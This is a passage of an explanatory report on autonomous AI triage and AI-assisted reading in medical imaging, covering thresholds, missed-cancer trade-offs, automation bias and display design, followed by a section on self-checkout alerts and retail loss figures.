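The researchers knew about the 11 cancers only because radiologists had read every scan in the standard strategy. A programme that stops having radiologists read low-risk scans loses that information. At the Spanish rate of one findable cancer per 1,800 cleared scans, a spot-check of 500 cleared scans has about a 76% chance of including none, so a clean result would prove little. A programme would also need to trace later cancers back to the scans it had cleared. The Spanish researchers call for automated checks of image quality and continuous monitoring of the software before anyone adopts such a system, as quoted in Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting*.

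The paired design can't show the effect on interval cancers either. When the standard strategy found a cancer that the AI strategy missed, doctors could treat it, so it couldn't appear later as an interval cancer.

### Where to set the threshold

Programmes often choose a threshold based on how much reading they want to save. Vara set its software to tag about 60% of scans as normal, and *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review of ways to combine AI with human reading, describes a simulation that set its threshold to exclude about half. This is a practical way to plan staffing, but it doesn't limit the number of missed cancers.

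*Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening* shows the trade-off within a single system. Its researchers took 2,652 mammograms that radiologists had already read, including 653 with cancer, and calculated what each threshold would exclude. Applied to 10,000 women, of whom 70 have a detectable cancer, their percentages give these results:

| Scores cleared | Scans cleared | Human readings | Cancers nobody sees |
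|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20,000 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1,700 | 16,600 | 0.7 |
| 1 to 5 | 4,700 | 10,600 | 4.9 |

Clearing scores 1 and 2 saves 3,400 readings and misses 0.7 cancers, or one cancer for every 4,900 readings saved. Raising the threshold to 5 saves another 6,000 readings but misses 4.2 more cancers, or one for every 1,400. The average over the whole cleared group hides this higher miss rate, so a designer should look at the scans just below the threshold.

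The test from the previous section can help decide which scans people should read. At $12 a reading, it costs about $58,000 to have people read the scans with scores of 1 and 2 for each cancer they could find, and about $17,000 for scores 3 to 5. If a missed cancer does $50,000 of harm, the programme should clear the first group and keep reading the second. The Spanish trial is near the borderline, at about $43,000 of reading for each of the 11 cancers. These figures exclude the cost of needless recalls, which would favour clearing more scans.

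Newer software seems to miss fewer cancers for the amount of reading it saves. In PRAIM, the 57% of scans tagged normal contained 1.6% of the cancers that radiologists found. The 64% of scans cleared in Spain contained 4.4% of all the cancers that either strategy found. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a Norwegian study of past tomosynthesis scans in which triage could have cut human reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. The percentages are only roughly comparable, because the studies used different software and screened different women, and the older one had an artificially large share of cancers. None of the studies counts cancers that the radiologists also missed.

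The programme in the first table clears 6,000 of its 10,000 scans. Those 6,000 would probably include about one cancer that a radiologist would have found, based on the German figures, or about three, based on the Spanish figures.

A threshold can also stop working as intended when the software moves to a new hospital. Google tested its mammography AI on past scans from Britain's National Health Service, then ran it on live cases at 12 sites without letting it affect anyone's care. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that the live cases differed enough from the earlier data that the threshold needed recalibrating. In a system that clears scans, a miscalibrated threshold could leave hundreds more women's scans unread without anyone noticing, or send radiologists hundreds of extra scans.

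The staff time saved may be smaller than the percentages suggest. In Norway, reading all 247,122 screening exams in 2024 took radiologists 6.5 person-years, according to *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*. That is about 9% of the radiologist positions at the country's breast centres. Cutting the reading by 60% would free roughly four full-time radiologists nationwide, though extra recalls would take up some of that time.

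### Autonomous products in use

ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, clears chest X-rays that it rates as normal with high confidence and leaves the rest to a radiologist. The Swedish medical imaging company Sectra completed its purchase of Oxipit in April 2026 (Sectra, 2026). ChestLink's CE Class IIb certificate under the EU's medical device rules allows its sale in the European Economic Area but not in the United States. A clinic in Kaunas uses it for routine check-ups of employees and drivers so that healthy people can go home soon after the X-ray, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Oxipit secures Lithuanian ChestLink contract*.

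ChestLink's threshold appears cautious. AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting* describes an evaluation in which the software cleared 9,821 of the 37,048 X-rays that clinicians had judged normal, or about a quarter. The software also called 426 X-rays normal that the clinician had not, but only 15 of these disagreements mattered clinically, about one for every 650 X-rays cleared. Whether this is acceptable depends partly on how often radiologists miss something important on similar X-rays.

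In a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, the researcher Louis Plesner argues that software that reports X-rays as normal by itself has to be more sensitive than a radiologist, because radiologists take the patient's situation into account and the software doesn't. Even with that requirement, Plesner's team estimated that AI could have reported more than 20% of all the chest X-rays in its hospital-based study.

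LumineticsCore handles the whole diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. A trained operator at a clinic photographs the back of each eye, and the software gives a result within 30 seconds. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised it in 2018 under its former name, IDx-DR, through the De Novo route for new types of device. It was the first autonomous AI diagnostic system the agency had authorised, according to Digital Diagnostics' *FDA permits marketing of LumineticsCore®*. The company advertises on its *LumineticsCore®* product page that no specialist needs to read the images, and lists a billing code that clinics can use to get paid for the test.

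The case for leaving out the human reviewer is different for LumineticsCore because it can test people at an ordinary clinic visit who might never have seen an eye specialist, whereas mammography triage removes a reading that would otherwise take place. An eye specialist can also re-examine anyone who tests positive, but nobody checks a false "normal", as with a cleared mammogram.

### The argument over chest X-rays

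Clearing some normal X-rays is a narrow task. In December 2025, RSNA held a debate on the broader question of whether AI should read and report chest X-rays without a radiologist.

Saurabh Jha, a radiologist at the University of Pennsylvania, argued that AI should read chest X-rays on its own. He said hospitals take so many that most now serve to confirm that a tube is in the right place or that a patient's lungs are no worse than the day before, rather than to diagnose anything. Carey, in *Is AI ready for autonomous reads of chest x-rays?*, reports that Jha compared them with a white blood cell count, which a machine produces and no pathologist repeats. For X-rays taken with portable machines, Jha proposed a report with three parts: the position of tubes and lines, whether the lungs contain more or less air than before, and whether air has leaked into the chest around a lung. Klenske, in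 RSNA's *Daily Bulletin*, reports that Jha also said AI saves little work if a radiologist has to check every image.

Warren Gefter, a retired head of chest radiology at the same university, called fully autonomous reading "a pipe dream for the foreseeable future". Gefter pointed to AI-written reports that described a hip implant on a chest X-ray or compared the image with earlier scans that didn't exist. Hospitals also lack reliable ways to detect in real time when a model's accuracy is falling, and Gefter considers such monitoring essential if no radiologist reads the scans.

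The two sides were closer than the format suggests. Gefter accepted autonomous AI for some narrow jobs, such as identifying normal X-rays, or screening for tuberculosis where doctors are scarce. Jha's three-part report is narrow too. They disagree about whether a chest X-ray is a measurement or an open-ended search. If a doctor only wants to know where a tube ended up, software can report its position, and nothing more is needed. But the same image might show an early tumour that nobody was looking for, and Jha's report has no field for it. A hospital that automates these reports has to decide whether it still expects anyone to find such a tumour.

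The debate's judge, Stanford radiologist Amy Hong, sided with neither speaker on the day. In RSNA's *AI and Chest X-Rays*, Hong later described AI as "a weak soloist" and set three conditions for autonomy: no invented findings, consistent results, and clear legal rules, including on who is responsible for a missed finding. When Hong compared four AI models that write reports, the share of reports with invented content ranged from 5% to 55%.

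Those rates are for models from 2025 or earlier, and Hong expected the problem to be solved "very soon", so the rates are a poor guide to how newer models perform. The wide range matters more to a hospital choosing a product, because one model's safety is little evidence that another is safe. Hong's demand for no invented findings is stricter than any standard hospitals set for radiologists, who make mistakes too. A fairer test would compare how much harm models and radiologists cause. Gefter's point about monitoring holds however good the model is, because the images it receives can still change.

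In an informal poll by the *Daily Bulletin*, 68.4% of respondents agreed with Gefter and 31.6% with Jha.

### Giving people and AI separate jobs

Pranav Rajpurkar, an AI researcher at Harvard, and Eric Topol, a physician at Scripps Research, think hospitals should stop asking radiologists and AI to work on the same judgment. Radiologists don't know when to trust the software and when to trust themselves, Rajpurkar says in RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, so they ignore some good advice and follow some bad. Rajpurkar and Topol propose three ways to divide the work:

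- **AI first.** The software prepares the case, for example by summarising the patient's records, and the radiologist then interprets the scan.
- **Doctor first.** The radiologist interprets the scan, and the software then drafts the report and suggests follow-up.
- **Case allocation.** AI handles some cases alone, radiologists handle others alone, and the two share the rest.

A hospital could change whether AI or the doctor goes first over the course of a day. Rajpurkar and Topol give the example of a trauma centre that lets AI go first on chest X-rays overnight and has the doctor go first when teaching trainees.

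The mammography trials support only part of this proposal. The Spanish strategy allocated cases and saved a great deal of work, with fairly few cancers missed as a result. But the extra cancers it found came from scans that radiologists and AI read together, the kind of sharing Rajpurkar and Topol distrust. MASAI's results also came from radiologists who had AI help. Sharing a judgment may work better for spotting a suspicious area on a mammogram than for more open-ended diagnosis, where Topol says several recent studies of generative AI found no benefit from combining doctors and AI.

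Case allocation also relies on the software to identify which cases it can't handle. Sarah Verboom, a researcher at Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands, led a study of mammograms in which AI decided the cases it was confident about and passed the rest to radiologists. Allegretto reports in *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* that this cut the radiologists' workload by 38% without changing detection or recall rates. Verboom's team also found that radiologists made more mistakes on the scans that the AI was uncertain about. A department that adopts case allocation should therefore expect its radiologists to make mistakes on a larger share of the scans they read, even if their skills haven't changed, because the easy scans no longer reach them.

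## Showing a radiologist what the AI found

Combining a radiologist with an AI system is useful because they make different mistakes. The Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz gives Knowable Magazine the example of an imaginary AI tool that finds 95% of the nodules (small round growths) on chest CT scans, while radiologists find 90%. He expects a radiologist to find some of the 5% that the AI misses. If the nodules the AI misses are no harder for the radiologist than any others, then out of 1,000 nodules the AI would miss 50, and the radiologist would find about 45 of those.

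| | Radiologist finds it | Radiologist misses it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI finds it | 855 | 95 | 950 |
| AI misses it | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The radiologist and the AI both miss only 5 nodules, or 0.5%. A radiologist who ignores the AI misses 100, including 95 that the AI found. Simply following the AI leaves 50 missed, and 45 of those are nodules the radiologist would have found alone. A good display helps the radiologist find the 95 without losing the 45. Finding the 45 depends on the radiologist still searching the scan independently, so the display has to protect that search. The table leaves out false alarms, which are why a radiologist can't just accept every flag.

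Radiologists and AI make different mistakes. In Sweden's ScreenTrustCAD study, two radiologists found 250 breast cancers and the AI found 246. AuntMinnie reports that the three together found 269, so the radiologists found 23 that the AI missed, and the AI found 19 that both radiologists missed. These totals don't include cancers that all three missed.

But the mistakes usually overlap more than the table assumes, because some cases are hard for everyone. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes eight pathologists who diagnosed the same cases with and without AI, at least four weeks apart. The AI was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 assisted readings. In at least 81 of those (68%), the pathologist had also been wrong without AI, compared with at most 18% of all unassisted readings. If radiologists missed 68% of the nodules that the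 AI missed, both would miss 34 nodules instead of 5. Changing how the AI's findings are displayed can't remove this overlap, though a bad display can increase it.

### Trusting the machine too much

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A *commission error* is following a wrong flag or instruction. An *omission error* is missing something because the machine didn't flag it.

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who did a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the systems and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), the participants were 80 student volunteers, and those with only the flight instruments did much better than those who also had the computer. The students weren't pilots, but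 those with the computer could have ignored it and read the same instruments.

Another experiment by Skitka and colleagues found that training people about automation bias reduced their commission errors but not their omission errors. A trained person can at least question a wrong flag. Two-person crews also made both errors as often as people working alone, so double reading may not prevent these errors if both radiologists see the same AI output.

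Alberdi and colleagues (2009) object to using the word "over-reliance" for all omission errors, because these errors can have several causes and training doesn't address all of them. For example, one radiologist may trust the software too much, while another may spend so long checking its marks that they have little time left for the rest of the image.

Before modern AI, radiologists read mammograms with *computer-aided detection* (CAD), software that marks suspicious areas on a scan. Clinics in the United States adopted it widely, and insurers paid for it. The breast radiologist Filippo Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, recalls that later studies of hundreds of thousands of women did not show the expected benefit. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites an experiment in which wrong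 CAD marks made radiologists miss cancers they had found when reading alone. It also cites a large study in which accuracy, measured as AUC, was 0.871 with CAD and 0.919 without. AUC is the chance that a reader rates a random scan with cancer as more suspicious than a random healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

### What wrong advice does to radiologists

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a scan looks. Each scan came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

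| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These alarming numbers don't predict what happens in a clinic. The suggestions didn't come from a real AI product, as *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, and 30% of them were wrong. The radiologists also never rated the scans without a suggestion, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *New Study AI Bias and Mammography Assessment*, so the experiment can't separate the effect of bad advice from the effect of hard scans.

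In the lung pathology study, pathologists gave the same diagnosis as the AI in 93 of the 120 readings where it was wrong, but in 81 of those 93 they had also been wrong without the AI. Counting all 93 as automation bias would therefore greatly overstate the problem. Pathologists gave up a correct diagnosis for the AI's wrong one only 12 times, while 477 wrong diagnoses became correct with AI help. Hard scans may also explain some of the errors in the mammography experiment, although a fall of 60 percentage points is probably too large for them to explain all of it.

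A newer British experiment did include unaided reading. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme read 60 mammograms without AI, then again six weeks later with a commercial product that marks suspicious areas. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers the AI had missed and 14 healthy cases it had wrongly marked.

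On the 14 missed cancers, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%, so they missed about 45% of the cancers they would otherwise have found. If a radiologist missed the same share of the 45 nodules in the first table but accepted all the AI's correct flags, the combined misses would rise from 5 to about 25, which is still half as many as the AI would miss alone.

On the 14 wrongly marked healthy cases, specificity rose from 21% to 39%, so the readers did better with false flags than with no flags. The scores attached to the marks may explain this, since a low score may have reassured readers. The software displayed any area that scored at least 10 out of 100, and AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a healthy case with three marks that scored 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious there without AI,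 and only two did with it. The researchers suggest that readers gave false marks a "quicker, more superficial review", according to Hall (2026) in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*.

The researchers also tracked the readers' eyes. On the missed cancers, the readers paused to look at something 0.44 times a second with AI and 0.47 times without. Pesapane attributes the misses to this difference. But a 6% drop in how often they paused is small compared with losing 45% of the cancers, so the readers may have looked at many of the tumours and decided they were harmless.

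The experiment probably exaggerates how often this happens. The AI was wrong in 28 of the 60 cases, far more than a hospital would tolerate, and the readers had little experience of using it. They also always read the cases without the AI first. The experiment is still good evidence that expert readers can cope well with wrong flags but badly with missing ones.

Less experienced readers struggle with wrong flags too. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on brain scans, some of which the AI had wrongly marked. Inexperienced readers called the wrongly marked scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI.

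### Ignoring correct advice

A radiologist can also fail to use correct advice. *External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception* tested software for detecting a condition in which part of a child's bowel slides into the next part and can block it. The software found 81.7% of cases on X-rays. Three radiologists found 49.7% without its help and 47.6% with it. Their specificity rose from 77.1% to 93% with its help, so they seem to have used the software to rule the condition out but disregarded it when it flagged a case.

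The most detailed study of this problem is *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), the latest version of a 2023 paper. In it, 227 radiologists diagnosed chest X-rays from a set of 324 patients. With each X-ray, they saw the AI's estimate of how likely each condition was, the patient's clinical history, both, or neither. The researchers compared the participants' answers with the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

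The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists could see the AI's estimates, their own moved about 18% closer to them, but their diagnoses didn't improve on average. AI help improved diagnoses when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and made them worse when its estimate was in the middle of the range, and these effects roughly cancelled out. Seeing the clinical history reduced the radiologists' error by 4%.

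To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues fitted an equation to the radiologists' answers. Leaving out random error, it is:

**log(final odds) = 0.88 × log(own odds) + 0.26 × log(strength of the AI's evidence)**

The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely the AI is to give that estimate when the patient has the condition than when they don't. Suppose a radiologist thinks a patient has a 20% chance of pneumonia, or odds of 1 to 4, and the AI's evidence has a strength of 10. If the two judgements were independent, the radiologist should multiply the odds by 10, giving 10 to 4, or a 71% chance. The equation predicts that a typical radiologist will settle on about 35%.

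Giving the AI too little weight can't by itself make a diagnosis worse, since the radiologist still moves in the right direction. The harm comes about because radiologists also treated the AI's estimate as separate evidence, although it was based on the same X-ray they had read. If a radiologist has already allowed for a faint shadow that the AI is also reacting to, the AI's estimate adds little, and counting the shadow twice can move the radiologist further from the truth. Asking the radiologist to read the scan first doesn't fix this, because both judgements still come from the same image.

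Distrust doesn't seem to be the main reason for the neglect. The radiologists had seen 50 examples of the AI's work beforehand, and only 16% later called it inaccurate. Financial incentives for accuracy made no significant difference. The AI model dated from 2019, and radiologists might respond differently to a better one. But *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also found, in an experiment, that people gave AI recommendations too little weight.

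It is hard to tell which radiologists benefit from AI, so hospitals would struggle to give it only to them. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) analysed data on 140 radiologists from the same experiment, covering 15 conditions. Neither years of experience, specialising in chest imaging nor previous use of AI predicted who would benefit.

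Weaker radiologists didn't reliably gain more from AI either. Yu and colleagues found a strong link between lower skill and greater improvement when they measured both on the same cases, but the link was no longer statistically significant when they used separate cases. Using the same cases can make weaker radiologists appear to gain more, because someone who does badly partly through bad luck will tend to do better on a second attempt, with or without AI.

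The accuracy of the AI's estimate mattered more. When the estimate was within 20 percentage points of the reference answer, the radiologists' own error fell by 0.7 points on average. When it was more than 80 points off, their error rose by about 17 points. Only 371 readings had estimates that far off, compared with 176,130 in the accurate group.

The experiments in which experienced readers did better measured resistance to wrong advice, while Yu and colleagues measured the overall benefit, so the results don't necessarily conflict. Someone who is good at resisting wrong advice may also resist right advice. Since seniority is a poor guide, a hospital would have to test its own radiologists with and without the AI.

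In ordinary practice, the gains and losses can leave little overall change. AuntMinnie's *AI mammography leads to no significant benefits in single-reader study* compares 24,520 screening mammograms that American radiologists read with AI in 2024 and 2025 to 21,630 from the two years before they had it. A before-and-after comparison can miss a benefit if something else changed at the same time. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that the gains in European screening trials will carry over to clinics where one radiologist reads each scan.

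### Before or after the first reading

The obvious way to protect a radiologist's independent judgment is to hide the AI's result until the radiologist has given an answer. Pesapane tells trainees to do this and calls it the easiest protection against anchoring on someone else's answer.

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) compared two ways of showing AI results to 19 veterinary radiologists. Each radiologist examined 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. One group saw the AI's results from the start, and the other saw them only after giving provisional answers. The second group agreed with the AI less often, whether the AI was right or wrong. They rarely changed their provisional answers when the AI disagreed, and they found its advice less useful. Giving two answers didn't take them noticeably longer.

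Hiding the AI's result therefore reduces automation bias but makes neglect worse. In the nodule example, a radiologist who reads first keeps all 45 nodules that the AI missed, but has to accept at least 50 of the AI's 95 extra nodules (53%) to miss no more than the AI would alone. A radiologist who rarely changes an answer will accept fewer and therefore miss more nodules than the AI.

The danger of seeing the AI's output first may also depend on how serious the finding is. The order made very little difference for findings that the veterinary radiologists considered critical or life-threatening. They may have checked those more carefully whatever the AI suggested.

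Reading the image first doesn't guarantee a proper second look either. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists rated mammograms, then saw the AI's output and could revise their answers. When they changed a rating, some said the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and others said they trusted the AI more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. A trainee can become more confident this way without looking at the image again or learning anything new about the patient.

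Showing the AI's results while a radiologist reads a scan doesn't reliably help. *Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation* tested whether radiologists would rate the same scan more consistently with the AI's results on the screen. Their consistency was 0.584 with AI and 0.573 without, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

If a designer wants an independent first reading, the software has to hide the AI's opinion everywhere, including in the list of waiting scans. In Germany's PRAIM study (Eisemann and colleagues), radiologists could see the "normal" tag in the worklist before opening a scan. The software also offered a tab that listed only the scans tagged normal, for faster reading. Radiologists who used this tab knew the AI's opinion of each scan before they looked at it.

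PRAIM's safety-net alert is a useful compromise because it interrupts the radiologist only when the radiologist and the AI disagree. A more thorough option is to make the AI a second reader and send disagreements to arbitration, which takes more staff time but doesn't require radiologists to admit they were wrong.

### Marks, scores and labels

The AI in the chest X-ray experiment gave only probabilities and didn't show where on the image a problem was, so a radiologist who disagreed had nothing specific to check. Marks on the image do direct radiologists' attention. RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025) describes a Dutch experiment in which 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer. With marks and scores from AI, the radiologists spent longer looking at the areas that contained real tumours and were better overall at telling cancers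 from healthy scans, but their average sensitivity, specificity and reading time did not clearly change.

Jessie Gommers, who co-led the study, thinks low scores reassured the radiologists and let them move quickly through healthy scans. This saves time when the AI is right, but if it has missed a cancer, the same reassurance could cause an omission error like those in the British experiment. A designer could keep the marks and hide low overall scores, although none of these experiments tested that.

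Radiologists can also misread a score. Pesapane warns that a score of 87 doesn't mean an 87% chance of cancer, because many products use a scale that ranks scans without estimating probabilities. A hospital could make the score more meaningful by using its own records to show, for example, that 12 of the last 100 women with a similar score had cancer.

It may help to tell the radiologist whether a mark came from a machine or a colleague. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists acted as second readers for mammograms from 220 women. The first reader was sometimes a radiologist and sometimes AI, and the second readers knew which it was in only half the cases. When they knew, they corrected 19.1% of the first reader's errors, compared with 13.6% when they didn't.

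The second readers were also more sceptical of AI than of colleagues. Their odds of correcting a first reader's error were about twice as high when the error came from AI. Most of this difference came from removing false marks, but they also dismissed 13 correct AI marks. Missed cancers remained a problem whether AI or a colleague had read first. The second reader found the cancer in only 20 of the 52 readings in which the first reader had missed it.

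Labels have limits, however. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* describes an earlier experiment in which people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from AI. Inaccurate advice made participants less accurate whether or not it was labelled as AI advice.

### Stating uncertainty

Since the AI's middling estimates did the most harm in the chest X-ray experiment, a designer might want to show when an estimate is uncertain. Nina Kottler, a radiologist and medical AI executive, gives Knowable Magazine the example of a tool that is wrong on 30% of scans in which the patient moved. No radiologist can remember facts like this about every product, so Kottler wants each result to come with an estimate of its reliability.

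Another option is to withhold uncertain results. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that this limits the damage from automation bias but makes clinicians miss more cases of disease. They may assume a missing result means nothing is wrong. A display should therefore make clear whether the AI found nothing or its result was too uncertain to show.

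*Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a system that makes this distinction, presented at the RSNA conference that ended on 3 December 2026. The system sorts mammograms into three zones: reliable positive results, reliable negative results, and uncertain cases in which radiologists should rely on their own judgement. The radiologist Manisha Bahl and colleagues compared it with ordinary AI and unassisted reading.

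| | Unassisted | Ordinary AI | AI with uncertainty zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 61.7% | 73.3% | 95% |
| Share of "clear" results that were right | 66.4% | 71.1% | 94.6% |

The study compared assisted with unassisted reading, so it tested human readers as well as images, but Bahl says that "larger reader studies are needed". The set of scans was also unusual. Roughly half must have shown cancer, compared with about 6 in 1,000 in German screening, because a third of unassisted "clear" results were wrong at that sensitivity. Neither specificity nor AUC changed significantly. Such a large rise in sensitivity at the same specificity would normally raise AUC too, so the study may have been too small to detect the change, or readers may have called more scans suspicious in general.

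Sarah Verboom's Dutch study also used the AI's uncertainty, but the researchers applied their strategy to more than 40,000 past exams, according to RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025). That can show whether the AI's confidence is a good way to sort scans, but not how a radiologist would react to seeing it on the screen.

### Explanations that help with checking

Some products add a *saliency map*, which colours the parts of an image that most influenced the AI's result. Pesapane points out that the map shows where the AI found something but not why, and that it can make a wrong answer more convincing. Yu and colleagues think explanations might help radiologists recognise bad advice, but their experiment didn't include any explanations.

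It is better to judge an explanation by whether it makes the AI's result easier to check. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* cites research linking automation bias to how complex the checking is. Sossavi and colleagues found a similar pattern in false AI marks on mammograms. Second readers removed 63% of the marks on large, harmless calcium deposits, which are usually easy to recognise, but only 21% of those on harmless masses.

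Earlier scans can make checking easier too. In the GEMINI study, described in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, AI flagged some mammograms for an extra human review. Senior readers dismissed more than half of these flags after looking at the women's previous mammograms. About 90% of the extra reviews took no longer than a routine reading. A display that shows the old image next to the flagged area may therefore help more than a coloured map, because a spot that hasn't changed for years is less worrying than a new one.

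### How often flags should appear

Extra marks take time to check. In the British experiment, the median reading time was 25 seconds for scans with no marks and 34 seconds for scans with four or more. Because readers can dismiss false marks, the researchers recommend setting the software to miss fewer cancers, but without increasing the number of marks. These aims conflict for any given product, so only better software can achieve both.

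GEMINI gives a rough estimate of how many extra flags it takes to find one more cancer. The AI flagged 1,345 mammograms for additional review, and 11 of the women had cancer. The researchers calculated that a stricter cut-off would have flagged 896 and found 10 of the 11. The looser cut-off therefore added 449 flags to find one more cancer, compared with about 90 flags per cancer at the stricter one.

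Even so, the looser setting could be worth it. At the $12 per reading used earlier, its 449 extra reviews cost about $5,400. It also recalled ten more women, nine of whom didn't have cancer, which adds $4,500 at $500 per false alarm. The total of about $9,900 is much less than the $50,000 of harm assumed for a missed cancer. One extra cancer found is too little evidence that the looser setting is better, but the comparison shows that a designer shouldn't reject a cut-off just because most of its flags are wrong.

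The calculation assumes that readers stay equally alert even when flags are rarely right, which may not be true. Jeremy Wolfe, who studies visual search at Harvard, told Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that people miss more targets as the targets become rarer. If triage removed half of the scans, only about 0.8% of the rest would have cancer, up from about 0.4%. Cancer is somewhat more common among flagged scans, but even at GEMINI's stricter setting, a radiologist would dismiss or clear about 89 flags for every one that led to a cancer diagnosis.

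## Setting alerts and staffing at self-checkout

A radiologist reads one scan at a time, usually after the patient has left, while a self-checkout attendant watches several kiosks at once. When a kiosk freezes, the customer is stuck until somebody comes, and an attendant who is busy at one kiosk isn't watching the others. Every alert takes up an attendant's time, so a store has to consider its staffing when it sets alerts.

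### From a missed scan to an attendant

Suppose a customer bags a tin of tuna that didn't scan, and the kiosk's scale or camera detects the problem. The kiosk could call the attendant straight away, but some stores let the customer try to fix it first.

Tesco, a British supermarket chain, introduced a system like this at some stores in 2025. According to the BBC's *Tesco shoppers mock 'VAR'-style cameras at self-checkout* (2025), an overhead camera detects the missed scan, and the kiosk replays the clip with the message "The last item wasn't scanned properly. Remove from bagging area and try again." If the customer scans the tin again, the sale continues without help from staff; otherwise, the attendant has to resolve the problem.

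Showing customers the replay makes them the first to check whether the camera was right. They know better than anyone what they put in the bag, but they also gain if the store misses an unscanned item. Some Tesco shoppers compared the replays to football's video referees, and one complained that the system punishes honest people. A Tesco employee who often watches 10 kiosks alone was grateful for the system.

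Customers can also leave without paying for anything, which retailers call a *walkaway*. Convenience Store (2026) describes the usual pattern, in which the payment fails and the customer leaves with the goods. Some of these customers probably think they have paid. Most systems that detect missed scans can't catch walkaways, because every item may have scanned correctly.

### What missed scans and walkaways cost

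The fullest figures come from the *Self-Checkout Loss Report 2026* by Matt Hopkins, a criminologist at the University of Leicester. ECR Retail Loss, an industry group that studies how shops lose stock and money, commissioned the work, and 39 retailers with a combined turnover of €1 trillion took part. The University of Leicester (2026) gives these averages:

| Type of loss | Share of self-checkout transactions | Cost per incident |
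|---|---|---|
| Missed scan | 1% to 4.8% | €2.50 |
| Wrong product chosen from the menu | 0.18% to 0.2% | €1.50 |
| Walkaway | Much rarer than missed scans | €88 |

One walkaway costs as much as 35 missed scans, so a store could lose more money to walkaways even if they are much rarer. It is hard to tell how common they are. Everseen's *Retail Shrink Statistics* (2026), a page by a company that sells checkout cameras, quotes the loss report as finding 90 walkaways for every 10,000 additional self-checkout transactions. At €88 each, they would cost 79 cents per transaction. But the same page puts all self-checkout losses at about 0.46% of self-checkout sales. Walkaways alone would exceed that unless the average transaction were at least €172, far more than most people spend at a kiosk. The figures may come from different retailers, or staff may have stopped many of the 90 before the store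 lost anything.

Stores lost 22% more on average in the first year after they installed self-checkout. Everseen gives the increase as 0.26 percentage points, which implies that losses rose from about 1.2% of sales to about 1.4%. The Grocer reports a 33% gap between stores with and without self-checkout, but those stores may differ in other ways, such as size or local crime, so the before-and-after figure is probably the better estimate of self-checkout's effect.

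The Grocer reports that self-checkout losses have grown as a share of total store sales since 2018, while Convenience Store reports that total losses are no higher than they were then. Both can be true if stores have reduced their other losses. *The Shrink Story Is Changing* (2026), from the American food retailers' trade association FMI, reports that retailers are less concerned about self-checkout losses than they were a year earlier, and partly credits better oversight.

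Nobody knows how much of the loss is theft, and the retailers' own estimates range from 6% to 80%. Colin Peacock of ECR Retail Loss told The Grocer that "ordinary people making everyday mistakes" cause most of the loss, but that is hard to establish when the estimates vary so much. A store can still ask for another scan without knowing the customer's motive.

### Which measures reduce losses

The loss report also collects results from retailers that tried to reduce their losses. The training figures below come from Everseen, and the rest come from the University of Leicester and The Grocer.

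| Measure | Reported result |
|---|---|
| On-screen prompts to check or rescan | Customers correct the problem in more than 80% of cases |
| Exit gates | 28% fewer walkaways at one retailer; store losses fell by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points over 12 months |
| Screens that show customers on camera as they scan | Losses fell by 12% |
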